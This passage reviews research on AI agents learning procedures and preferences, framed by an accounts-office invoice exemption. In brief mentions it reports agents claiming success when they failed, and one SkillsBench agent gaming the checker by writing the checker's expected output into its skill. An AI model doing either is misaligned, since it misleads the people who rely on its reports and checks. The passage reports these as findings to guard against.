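A common first step is to draw a directly-follows graph, a diagram with an arrow from each activity to the next and a count of how often that sequence occurred. This graph doesn't show the haulier's custom, because the haulier's invoices follow the same arrows as the stationer's and the graph doesn't record amounts. The agent can find the pattern only if it looks at invoices over £5,000 separately.

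Even then, it may lose the pattern by filtering out rare cases. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) describes turning eight years of records from an open-source software project, some 21,000 events, into a set of agents. A program sorted the contributors into eight roles, split the log by role and mined each role's usual sequences and constraints. Language models then wrote the agents from the results. To remove infrequent behaviour, the program dropped any activity or arrow whose count was below about 2% of the number of events in that role's log. Suppose the accounts office had 400 invoices over the limit last year, with five events each. The cutoff would be 40 occurrences, and the haulier's eleven invoices would fall well below it. The filter makes sense for learning the normal procedure, but it removes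 the rare cases that a new employee most needs to hear about.

Conformance checking instead starts with the written procedure and lists where each case differs from it, so it would flag all eleven invoices. It would also be clear that skipping the supervisor was systematic. If staff forgot the second approval at random on eleven invoices in 400, the chance that they would forget it on all eleven of the haulier's invoices would be (11/400)¹¹, which is effectively zero. But the log would look the same whether the cause was an agreed exemption, a clerk's bad habit or a fraud.

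*A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) sets out an order for working through such cases. The analyst first checks whether the log is wrong, for instance because the supervisor signed on paper, and then whether the written procedure contains a mistake. The third check is whether the case is a justified exception that people left out of the procedure for practical reasons, as the haulier would be if the clerk is right. Anything that remains is a true deviation, and the analyst judges whether it helps or harms the business.

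Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, argue that a pattern mined from a log describes what people did, given their incentives and workarounds at the time, and does not authorise an agent to do the same. They propose that a recommendation drawn from a log should come with its evidence and a statement of who has authorised the action, and that tests should give agents credit for asking or refusing when either is missing. The paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet built the test.

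### From evidence to a skill

Suppose the agent has found the eleven invoices, the clerk has explained the custom and the supervisor has confirmed it. The agent can now turn this information into a skill.

1. **Collect the evidence.** The agent gathers the haulier's eleven traces, the written policy and the supervisor's reply. It also takes some large invoices from other suppliers for comparison.
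2. **Split the work into steps.** The clerk opens the invoice, matches it to the order, approves it and releases the payment. The agent leaves out scrolling, and the unrelated email that the clerk answered halfway through.
3. **Separate constants from variables.** The invoice number and total change each time, while the supplier stays the same. The approval limit looks like a constant but may change, so the skill should tell the agent to look it up. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a system that replays recorded tasks, a human or agent reviewer confirms which typed inputs may safely vary.
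4. **State when the procedure applies.** Here that means invoices from this haulier above the current limit. If the agent wrote "haulage firms" instead, it would exempt suppliers that nobody had approved.
5. **Add exceptions and checks.** The agent should stop if the haulier's bank details have changed or no order matches the invoice. At the end it should check that the payment appears exactly once.
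6. **Store the skill.** The agent saves it with a short description and a link to the supervisor's reply, so that an auditor can see where the exemption came from.
7. **Retrieve it.** When the next invoice arrives, the agent searches the descriptions and opens the full text of any skill that seems to fit.

### The agent's own successful runs

Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, has automated most of these steps. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that learns from traces of finished tasks. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so the service builds new skills only from successes that a registered tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed. One model, the Reflector, drafts the skill and cites an event in the trace for every claim. A second, the Curator, checks the claims against those events and compares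 the draft with existing skills. Ordinary code confirms that the cited events exist, and scanners look for leaked personal data and for malicious instructions hidden in the trace. By default, a skill that passes these checks goes into use without human approval, though a firm can require approval.

One confirmed success is enough to create a skill. To limit the risk, the service gives each skill a weight that affects its place in search results:

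w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here *n* is the number of separate successes behind the skill, *t* is the number of later uses with a confirmed result, and *s* is how many of those succeeded. The constant *k* sets how much the original evidence counts. If *k* is 4, a skill based on one success starts with a weight of 0.5. Three successful uses raise it to 0.71, while a failure on the first use lowers it to 0.4.

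In the main experiment, a strong "teacher" model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task in three benchmarks. Zep compiled skills from the teacher's confirmed successes. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The ranges below cover all three models at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Teacher | Cheaper models without skills | Cheaper models with skills |
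|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench: customer support at a bank | 97 | 57.2% | 13.1–46.4% | 21.6–52.8% |
| AppWorld: writing code to operate everyday apps | 147 | 97.3% | 68.5–92.7% | 87.3–98.0% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym: office operations under written policies | 625 | 52.8% | 27.7–49.9% | 37.9–58.3% |

The pass rate rose in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, by between 4.5 and 18.8 percentage points. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, each cheaper model did better with skills at its lowest effort than without skills at its highest effort.

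The gains depended heavily on whether the teacher had solved the task. On banking tasks that the teacher solved in all four attempts, skills raised the cheaper models' pass rate by 17 points on average. The gain was 5 points on tasks it solved only some of the time and 0.6 on tasks it never solved. The difference was smaller on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the gains were 11 to 18 points on tasks the teacher had passed and 2 to 6 on those it had failed. A company could therefore pay for a strong model to work out a procedure once and have a cheaper model repeat it, but the skills would give the cheaper model little help on tasks the strong model had failed.

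The experiment mainly measures how well a model repeats a task that another model has already done, whereas an accounts office usually has new invoices to process. AppWorld is closer to that situation because each of its scenarios comes in three versions with different details. When a skill came from a different version of the same scenario, the pass rate changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 points in eight of the nine combinations. The models were already passing most AppWorld tasks, so there was little room for improvement. In the banking test, the skills also contained the names of tools that the agent would otherwise have had to find in a knowledge base, and Chalef and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the names alone.

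Skills did transfer clearly to new cases in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned from its own games and then played in unfamiliar rooms. Skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% when the worked example in its prompt always showed the same type of chore, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the chore. However, chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table are more uniform than most office work.

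*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and Microsoft, gives a better idea of what to expect on new office tasks. The researchers compiled skills from some customer and employee support tasks and tested them on held-out cases. Without skills, GPT-5.4 passed 48.9% of them. The best method compared successful and failed runs of the same tasks, then wrote the skill as an ordered plan. It added 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.1). On a second benchmark, of work in banking, law and consulting, the largest gain was 1.6 points.

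Kang and colleagues also repeated the process with the same traces without telling the model which runs had succeeded. The gain on support tasks fell to 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Companies often don't know which runs succeeded, because either nobody has checked or privacy rules prevent it.

Both studies found skills that applied a rule too widely. In AppWorld, one version of a task covered songs the user had "liked and downloaded", and another covered songs the user had "liked or downloaded". Zep's compiler merged the two procedures and kept only one rule, which made some models do worse on that scenario. In the MIT and Microsoft study, a car insurance skill presented a state-specific requirement as a general one. In that domain, ordered plans helped more when the model wrote them without knowing the outcomes, possibly because they then contained fewer overgeneralized rules.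 The study's other type of skill, which describes the relevant records and rules without ordering the steps, did worse when the model didn't know the outcomes.

An agent would not discover the haulier's exemption by learning from its own successes, however well the compiler worked. The agent follows the written policy and sends the £6,200 invoice to the supervisor, who signs it, and the haulier gets paid. Every check passes, so the resulting skill includes the needless signature as a step.

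## Are the instructions agents write for themselves any good?

An agent-written skill can contain a mistake, such as the needless signature, and still help if the rest of the procedure is right. To measure the net effect, researchers give agents the same tasks with and without model-written instructions. In some studies agents did clearly worse with the instructions, and in others the instructions matched or beat those written by people. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information the model had when it wrote them.

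### Writing a skill before trying the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including office work, finance and software engineering, and a program checks each result. Every task comes with "curated" skills, which people contributed. These explain how to handle a class of problems without giving the answer to the specific task.

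To test self-written skills, the researchers used two sessions. In the first, an agent read the task and looked through its files, but was told to write skills rather than solve the task. In the second, a new agent attempted the task with those skills but without the first agent's reasoning.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
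| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the agents' scores by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. These figures come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version gave an average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills, and other writers still quote that figure.

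Curated skills will probably help a company less than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

They also read a small number of runs to find out why self-written skills did so badly. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions shared a single run, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the second agent produced anything. The clearest success came from a form of cheating, in which the first agent found out what the checking program looked for and wrote it into the skill.

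Some self-written skills also presented a guess as a rule. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the scan was in millimetres, and included a script to convert the units. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and got a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was correct. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept either reading, so the task was arguably ambiguous, but the self-written skill stated the units as fact.

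The accounts office could run into the same trouble with VAT. Suppose the agent notes that the £5,000 limit applies before 20% VAT, when it applies to the total including VAT. Every invoice with a total between £5,000 and £6,000 would then go through on one approval.

The audit doesn't fully explain the losses. A skill that no agent opens should leave the score roughly unchanged, yet Codex and Gemini each lost more than 11 points. Li and colleagues picked runs with extreme results, which may not be typical. They also say that the loss combines the effects of skill quality, problems finding the skills, and problems fitting two sessions together. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the whole arrangement, but it doesn't measure well how good the text was.

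*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) avoided the problem of unopened skills. Its agents wrote skills and used them within the same attempt, reloading them 97.7% of the time. The study covered 17,820 attempts at finance tasks, such as building a portfolio or checking one against a client's limits. On a scale of 0 to 100, the agents averaged 36.6 without skills, 37.1 with self-written skills and 52.8 with curated ones. These averages exclude one of the nine models, which ran out of turns on every attempt.

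An agent that wrote its own skills processed about twice as much text as an agent without skills, and the writing counted toward its limit of 12 turns.

Much of the curated skills' advantage came from software. The packages combined written guidance with tested calculation tools. When Bek and colleagues tested each part separately, agents scored 42.2 with the documents alone and 56.1 with the tools alone. A self-written document should therefore be compared with a human-written document. The gap between those two was about 5 points, while the gap between a self-written document and the full package was nearly 16.

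The documents helped partly by telling agents which words to use. In one task, agents had to name the main risks in a portfolio, and the scoring program accepted only four labels, which the human-written document listed. When the researchers later scored this task more leniently, the curated skills' advantage fell from 37.6 points to 7.9. Knowing the expected labels is still useful, since an accounts office also has its own names for things.

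In a smaller follow-up with four models, the researchers removed a limit that had cut long documents short. Agents using skills they had written themselves then scored 3.9 points out of 100 higher than agents with no skills (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4). Agents using human-written documents scored a further 6.6 points higher. The original finding of almost no benefit therefore seems partly due to the study's set-up.

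In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the models writing the skills more material. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks, each tied to a code repository or a set of long documents that the models could study. Six models wrote skills using five methods. A seventh model, MiniMax-2.5, then used all the skills and had three tries at each task.

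Without a skill, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With generated skills, it solved 10.8% to 14.4% of the repository tasks and 21.4% to 25.0% of the document tasks, depending on the method. The score for each combination of model and method has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

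Some of the tasks involved applying rules from specialist documents, the closest the benchmark comes to following an approval policy. On these, 44% of the failures came from misapplying a rule or losing track of the state of a case, and another 37% from wrong numbers or formulas. Skills also tended to do worse when the model had to write them before it knew what the tasks would be, much as a self-onboarding agent does when it spends its first week turning manuals into skills.

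### Better results, from other models and from experience

Generated skills did much better in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, by Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026). The paper's benchmark, AFTER, contains 382 workplace tasks from six jobs in technology companies, including project manager and data scientist. Each of its 22 skills has two versions, one that people adapted from public sources and one that a language model drafted as a broader reference. Thirteen models attempted the tasks, answering each in a single response, without tools and with the skill's text already in the prompt.

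Belikova and colleagues give detailed results for the four jobs in which skills made the most difference, covering 52 combinations of model and job. The generated skill beat the handcrafted one in 37 combinations and tied in two, and in 40 it beat having no skill. Weaker models generally gained more. On tasks for generative-AI engineers, the small model Gemma 4 E4B fully solved 15.3% without a skill and 29.5% with a generated one, while GPT-5.4 solved 40% with or without one.

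The average gain across all six jobs was only 2.8 points, and that figure is on the high side because it includes only the better-performing type of skill for each model.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills drawn from real attempts at tasks. One model, the "user", first worked through half of the tasks in a field. A second model, the "writer", read the traces and outcomes of those attempts and condensed them into one skill. The user then tried the other half of the tasks with the skill in its prompt. Six users, five writers and five fields made 150 combinations. The skill improved results in about three-quarters of them and worsened results in about a quarter. The average change works out to a gain of about 2.3 points.

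The study measures the two roles, writer and user, separately. Δ(E, M) is the change in user M's score when it works with a skill written by writer E.

Extraction efficacy of E = the average of Δ(E, M) over all users M

Target evolvability of M = the average of Δ(E, M) over all writers E

Extraction efficacy measures how well a model writes skills, and target evolvability measures how much a model gains from skills that others draw from its experience. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 gained between 4.3 and 14.7 points from the five writers' skills. Its target evolvability, the average of these gains, was 9.7, the highest of the six users. As a writer it came last, with an extraction efficacy of 1.7. The best writer was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that solved only 25% of the tasks itself but whose skills added 5.9 points on average. A company therefore can't assume that its strongest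 model will write the best skills.

Target evolvability partly reflects the quality of a model's own attempts, since each model's skill came from its own traces. To remove that effect, Huang and colleagues gave all six models the same skill. The gains still ranged from 1.8 to 9.5 points, so some models do benefit more from the same text.

### Context files for coding agents

Many programmers give their coding agents a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes a project and its conventions. Several agents can write the file themselves. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help, using four combinations of agent and model, with models from 2025. 300 tasks came from popular projects that had no context files, so the agents wrote the files. Another 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers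 had already written context files.

On the 138 tasks, agents succeeded 59.6% of the time with no context file, 57.8% with a file written by a model and 62.0% with one written by the developers. Neither type of file differed significantly from having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On the popular projects, model-written files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

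Model-written files raised the average cost of the work by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other. Agents followed the instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. When a context file mentioned a particular package manager, for instance, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Nearly all the files by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the right code sooner.

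*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three arrangements in 288 runs: no file, the developers' file in every prompt, and a set of reference pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks with no file and 55.6% with either of the other arrangements. Codex solved 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with the developers' file and 52.9% with the reference pages. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study had only 17 different tasks. Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time, and that a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks.

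One instruction did seem to change how Claude Code worked. One project's file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, the agent ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this only after the fact, on five tasks, so it may not hold up, but it is at least plausible because an agent could not easily have known in advance that the tests were slow.

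### Did the writer learn from real attempts?

The table below lists the results for instructions that models wrote.

| Study | What the writer had to go on | Change compared with no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The task and its files | −11.5 to −8.1 points |
| Bek and colleagues | The task | +0.5 points, or +3.9 in the follow-up |
| Zhou and colleagues | Code or documents, usually with the task | −3.0 to +1.6 points, by method |
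| Gloaguen and colleagues | The project's code and documentation | −1.8 and −0.5 points |
| Belikova and colleagues | No attempts at the tasks | Gains in 40 of 52 combinations |
| Huang and colleagues | Traces of real attempts, with the outcomes | +2.3 points on average |

Skills written from real attempts seem more promising, and the gains that Chalef and colleagues got from confirmed successes are consistent with this. But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and harnesses, so the table alone can't show that feedback caused the better results. An attempt also gives the writer new facts about the system, such as which tools exist, as well as feedback on whether it succeeded.

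The fairest test of feedback keeps the attempts the same and hides their outcomes. When Kang and colleagues did this, most of the gain on support tasks disappeared. Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts. Skills written from failed attempts alone were the worst in all three fields. The best mix of successes and failures varied by field, and for household chores in a text game it was mostly failures, because failed moves showed dead ends.

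Without feedback, repeated revision can ruin a good skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skills written by experts without any information about how the skills had performed, and the skills got worse with each round. They became more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, first losing the facts the model couldn't have supplied. In the accounts office, an agent that tidied up its skills every month might delete the haulier's exemption because it looks like a mistake.

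But feedback doesn't guarantee that a skill will work on new cases. Belikova and colleagues tested five systems that revise skills based on past attempts. One, EvoSkill, raised scores by 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lowered them by 2.7 on held-out cases. Hermes lost 1.4 points on held-out cases after learning from narrow experience but gained 18.0 when that experience was more varied.

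A skill developed for one job can also lower performance in another. A PDF-handling skill developed on project managers' work raised scores on their tasks by 11.7 points, but using project managers' skills on data scientists' tasks, or the reverse, lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries of documents, while data scientists wanted to extract data from them. A skill that an agent learned by reading invoices in the accounts office might likewise work badly in the legal department.

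### Did anyone test the skill before using it?

A test, such as running the script on an object of known mass, might have caught the millimetre error. But none of these studies compared the same skills with and without a test before use, so they can't show how much testing helps. They provide more evidence about which checks are unreliable.

A skill that looks sensible may not work well. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the skills differed by 5 points or more in practice, it chose the better one only 15.8% of the time. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that the method whose skills did best on real tasks got the lowest overall score in an automatic check of the skills' structure and content.

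Huang and colleagues then found three features that did predict success: naming the specific ways a task goes wrong, giving concrete steps, and listing risky actions to avoid. With these as criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers derived the criteria from skill pairs in the same experiment. But giving the criteria to the writers also raised scores in all nine combinations tried, by 1.55 points on average. Generic criteria such as clarity and completeness lowered scores by 0.59 points.

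Tests that an agent writes for its own skills may not be enough either. Li and colleagues had their agents write skills with Anthropic's skill-creator, which, according to *OpenSkill* (2026), runs test cases with and without a new skill and revises the skill based on the results. Zhou and colleagues included skill-creator among their five methods, and agents did no better with its skills than with none. An agent that misunderstands a task will presumably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

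Bek and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a chain of nine finance tasks, each using the previous one's results. In the first step, the agent turned a client's investment rules into a list of limits, but several were lost because the next step couldn't fully read the list's format. In later steps, the agent checked the portfolio against the shortened list and found nothing wrong, but it broke the client's actual rules in all 33 runs. The test covered one model and one set of rules, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In the accounts office, an agent with the wrong approval limit in its notes could audit its work every evening and always find it correct. To catch the error, the check has to use the limit in the accounting package or the written policy.

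A good test would also include invoices that the skill should not apply to. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills can fail when an agent uses them in the wrong context or follows them too rigidly. For the haulier's skill, that means including an invoice from a different haulage firm.

### Was missing knowledge the problem at all?

Instructions help only when they tell an agent something it doesn't know and can't easily look up. Gloaguen and colleagues had agents write context files as before, then deleted the rest of each project's documentation, including its guides and example code. Files of this kind had made no difference while the documentation was there, because they mostly repeated what an agent could read elsewhere in the project. Without it, they raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

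Khatri's results fit this account. He looked at attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one more fact might have been enough to pass. The agents had usually chosen the wrong design or made an error in the code, and the context file contained nothing that would have helped. In two of these cases he added the file and ran the task again, and it never turned a consistent failure into a success.

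*SkillsBench* shows how much a curated skill can help when an agent lacks knowledge. One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding, for which US government scientists use a particular statistical distribution. Agents solved it 1.9% of the time without skills, mostly because they improvised a method, and 68.5% of the time with a skill that named the standard method. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), skills that a system generated from human-made materials also improved agents' scores, from 45.0% to 56.8%. Model-written skills can therefore work well if the model has a source of outside knowledge.

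*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* also compared each expert skill with what a model would write about the same topic, and marked the items that only the expert had included. The agent was then given a short note to include those items in its plan. This raised the pass rate on *SkillsBench* by 4.8 points, although the skill contained nothing new. An agent apparently needs to notice the unfamiliar parts of a skill as well as have them.

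This helps to reconcile *SkillsBench* with AFTER. In *SkillsBench*, the same model wrote and used the skill, so the skill contained little information the model didn't already have. In AFTER, many other models used a language model's draft. Some of them were small and none could use tools to look anything up, so a skill could easily contain information they lacked. That would also explain why the weaker models tended to gain more, though Belikova and colleagues did not test this.

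Missing knowledge probably explains more of the disagreement than feedback does, but the two overlap, since trying a task is one way to discover what the instructions should say. Neither explains the losses that occurred because agents didn't open their skills or used up their time writing them. Those losses come from the set-up, and a company could prevent them by putting the skill in the prompt and having the agent write it outside working hours.

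### From code to invoices

Good instructions may help more with office work than the context-file studies suggest. Both studies used only Python, a language that models know well, and the projects usually came with documentation. An agent in an accounts office has more private rules and customs to learn. But there is little evidence that the difference is large. Curated skills in *SkillsBench* added 12.6 points on office tasks and 14.2 on finance tasks, compared with 11.6 on software engineering.

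The extra cost of following instructions probably carries over. If a skill requires checking every invoice against three documents, the agent is likely to check all three, even if the third never matters.

Feedback is harder to get in an office, which has no equivalent of a project's tests. Someone would need to check a sample of finished invoices and tell the agent which were wrong. Otherwise the agent would be revising its skills without feedback, which is what made the experts' skills worse.

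A general skill on processing invoices would probably make the accounts office agent more expensive to run and do little else, because the model can already handle invoices. Two lines about the haulier, with a link to the supervisor's confirmation, would give the agent information it could not otherwise have had.

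## How does an agent learn what people want?

The haulier's exemption is an exception to a rule, so somebody with authority had to confirm it. Much of what a new employee picks up is less formal. For example, the finance director likes the weekly payments summary in one paragraph with the total first, and the supervisor wants all queries in one message. These are personal preferences, which the director and the supervisor can drop at any time without giving a reason. A rule binds everyone who does the task, and only someone with the right authority can change it.

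An agent may store preferences and rules as one-line notes in the same memory, and confusing them does harm. Suppose a clerk twice tells the agent to skip the second approval because a supplier is chasing payment. If the agent notes that the clerk prefers fast payment, it has treated a financial control as a preference, and it may skip the approval whenever the clerk is in a hurry. Recording a preference as a rule is usually less serious. An agent that treats the finance director's preference for one-paragraph summaries as a rule might refuse to give an auditor a line-by-line table, or keep writing single paragraphs long after the director has left.

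OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction. A model may set aside a "guideline" because of contextual cues or a user's history. Instructions with more authority can be overridden only explicitly, by someone entitled to do so, and nobody can override the most basic rules. An agent can safely treat a preference about summaries as a guideline, but not an approval limit.

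### Edits, approvals and silence

People reveal their preferences in several ways, and most of them are ambiguous.

| Signal | In the accounts office | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "Put the total first" | The director meant only this week's summary |
| Correction | "No, that belongs under freight" | The agent got a fact wrong, and taste has nothing to do with it |
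| Edit to a draft | The supervisor deletes the greeting from an email | This particular supplier has annoyed her |
| Approval | The supervisor accepts a draft | She skimmed it |
| Silence | Nobody responds to the weekly summary | Nobody read it |

The weakest signals are also the most common, at least in consumer software. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) built test users from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions. Only about 5% of the evidence was explicit, such as a like or a comment, and in nearly 64% of the interactions the person scrolled past. The researchers never inferred a preference from a single skip, since the person might have been busy or distracted. They counted a preference as lasting only if at least 20 explicit actions or 100 implicit signals supported it.

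At that rate, an agent that sends one summary a week would need almost two years of silence to conclude anything. Jiang and colleagues chose their thresholds for social media. An office could reasonably use lower ones, but it would do better to rely on what people say and what they change.

### Learning from edits, step by step

Edits are useful because people make them anyway. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for learning from them called PRELUDE, and a method called CIPHER. The aim is to minimise the total amount of editing over T tasks:

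Total cost = Σ Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ), summed over tasks t = 1 to T

Here *yₜ* is the agent's draft, *y′ₜ* is the version the person ends up with, and Δ counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the person inserted, deleted or replaced. With CIPHER, a reply to a supplier who is asking about a late payment would go like this:

1. The agent searches its history for the most similar past tasks, up to five in the experiments, and retrieves the preference it noted for each.
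2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "short, no greeting, payment date first", and the agent writes its draft accordingly.
3. The supervisor edits the draft or leaves it alone.
4. If she changed more than a set amount, the model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the edits. If she changed little or nothing, the agent keeps the description it used.
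5. The agent stores the description alongside the task.

As with any other note, the supervisor can read the descriptions and correct them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. It reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. An agent that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Agents that learned a single preference for every kind of summary caused 20% to 35% more editing than the agent that learned nothing, because a style that suited one type of document didn't suit the others.

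GPT-4 played the user in these tests, editing each draft to fit a fixed preference. Seven people also compared summaries from CIPHER and the best rival method, and the majority favoured CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. Real supervisors are less consistent than GPT-4 was. They correct facts and style in the same edit, and they sometimes forward a draft they dislike without editing it because they are short of time. CIPHER would treat that draft as confirmation, save the wrong preference again, and retrieve it for the next similar email.

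Later work has studied training a model on edits as well as describing them in text. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version or to prefer it to the original, or can penalize the model according to how much the user edited. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) found that no single approach is always best and that a simple combination worked best in two domains. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) argues that requiring people to write texts from scratch so that a system can infer their style would probably make a product worse to use, because of the extra work.

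### When preferences change

People rarely say that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says she wants a different style of answer. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. The model has to choose which of five replies the user would now prefer. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually matches the old preference.

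Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

Newer models still struggle. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations, so finding them wasn't the difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, even though they had been told to record changed preferences.

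An agent shouldn't revise its notes every time somebody's life changes. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also surveyed 160 people for 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. If the supervisor is promoted, her old preferences are therefore still a good first guess, but the agent has good reason to ask whether she still wants all queries in one message.

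Jiang and colleagues found that written notes can work well when people's behaviour gives repeated evidence of a change. Across eight combinations of model and set-up, their agents correctly answered 57% to 80% of questions about changed or expired preferences. GPT-5.5 did best on these questions, using a running text summary of the user as its memory. Over the whole benchmark, this set-up scored 49.4% and read about 5,300 tokens per question. The same model with the full history scored 53.4% and read 417,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 53.7%.

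An agent also has to know when not to apply a preference. In the same benchmark, the systems answered 75% to 87% of general questions without including irrelevant personal details. *PairPref* (2026) points out that an agent can remember a preference correctly even when it doesn't suit the current answer. For example, the director's preference for short summaries shouldn't affect a report to the tax authority.

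One remedy is to record where each preference applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, defines a preference by user, context, attribute and time, and gives people different settings for work and private life. A note in this form might read "finance director, weekly payments summary, length, one paragraph, since March". The agent can then see that the preference doesn't apply to the tax report, and can use the date to judge when the preference may need checking.

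### Ask or guess?

Suppose a supplier offers a discount for early payment, and the agent is 90% sure that the supervisor would rather take it than keep the cash until the due date. A wrong guess would cost the firm £200, and asking would take £5 worth of the supervisor's time.

Expected loss from guessing = 0.10 × £200 = £20

Cost of asking = £5

Asking saves £15 on average. In general, the agent should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of guessing right, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of a question. In this case, it should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure.

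The calculation assumes that the supervisor's answer is always right. If she answers wrongly 5% of the time, asking costs £5 + (0.05 × £200) = £15, which is still less than guessing. At an error rate of 7.5%, asking costs £20, the same as guessing.

A stored guess can cost far more. If the agent saves its guess as a note and applies it to ten such invoices, the expected loss is 0.10 × £200 × 10 = £200, while one question still costs £5. That £200 is an average of a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing £2,000. Staff checks would reduce the loss. If somebody has a one-in-five chance of noticing each wrong payment, the mistake lasts for five payments on average, and the expected loss is at most £100. An agent should therefore be more willing to ask before saving a note than before taking a single action.

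*Value of Information* (2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts the burden of asking, and asks the user the most valuable question. It stops when no question is worth the burden. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people make a similar trade-off, so uncertainty matters most to them when a mistake would have serious consequences.

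An agent has less reason to ask when its mistakes are easy to correct. If it makes the weekly summary too long, the director cuts it in a minute and the agent learns from the edit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested REVOIR, a method that takes such corrections into account. On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the result, REVOIR often calculated that asking wasn't worthwhile.

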